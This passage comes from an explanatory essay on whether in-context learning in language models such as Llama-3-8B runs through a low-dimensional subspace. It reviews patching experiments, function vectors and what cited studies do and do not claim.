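Two numbers for the query and two for k are therefore enough to find the last digit. The model seems to use this low-dimensional code for at least part of the calculation, since removing the last-digit directions mostly spoiled only the last digit. But Hu and colleagues traced k only as far as the heads that collect it, so the later layers might combine it with the query in a less tidy way than these formulas do.

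Two-label classification is another good candidate for a low-dimensional computation, at least near the output, where the difference between the two labels' scores determines the answer. Translation and factual recall are much worse candidates. Their rules may be easy to select, but the answers depend on thousands of separate associations.

### What would support the stronger claim

To show that in-context learning is low-dimensional throughout, researchers would have to trace every stage and use the reverse patch at each one to confirm that the model needs the proposed subspace. For the French prompt, they would have to follow how the model compares the words in each pair, gathers the rule, combines it with *dog* and retrieves *chien*. A small subspace at layer 30 of 32 covers only one point near the end of that process.

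The hardest requirement is that the computation still work without the complement. Researchers could test this by replacing the complement with its average over many queries and rules, at every relevant position and in all layers at once, so that later heads couldn't recover the missing information from elsewhere. The switch model would fail this test because averaging everything except z deletes the query. If Llama-3-8B could still translate thousands of words with only a few dozen directions free to vary at each stage, that would be substantial evidence for the strong claim.

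Such a test needs many more queries than dimensions, because a 73-dimensional subspace could contain all the variation between 50 queries no matter how complex the full vocabulary is. The isolation test by Xu and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it kept about 1,180 dimensions and removed the rest from only one layer at a time.

None of the main studies claims that the whole computation is small. Tang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim this, or that one subspace explains all prompting behaviour. Some of their wording goes further, since they also call the subspace "the central causal bottleneck governing the model's logical inference". A bottleneck would leave no other route for useful information, but their own experiments found useful information in the subspace's complement. Todd and colleagues say that function vectors clarify one level of mediation and are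 not a complete account of in-context learning. Xu and colleagues say that a natural next step is to trace how the model turns the contents of their subspace into an answer.
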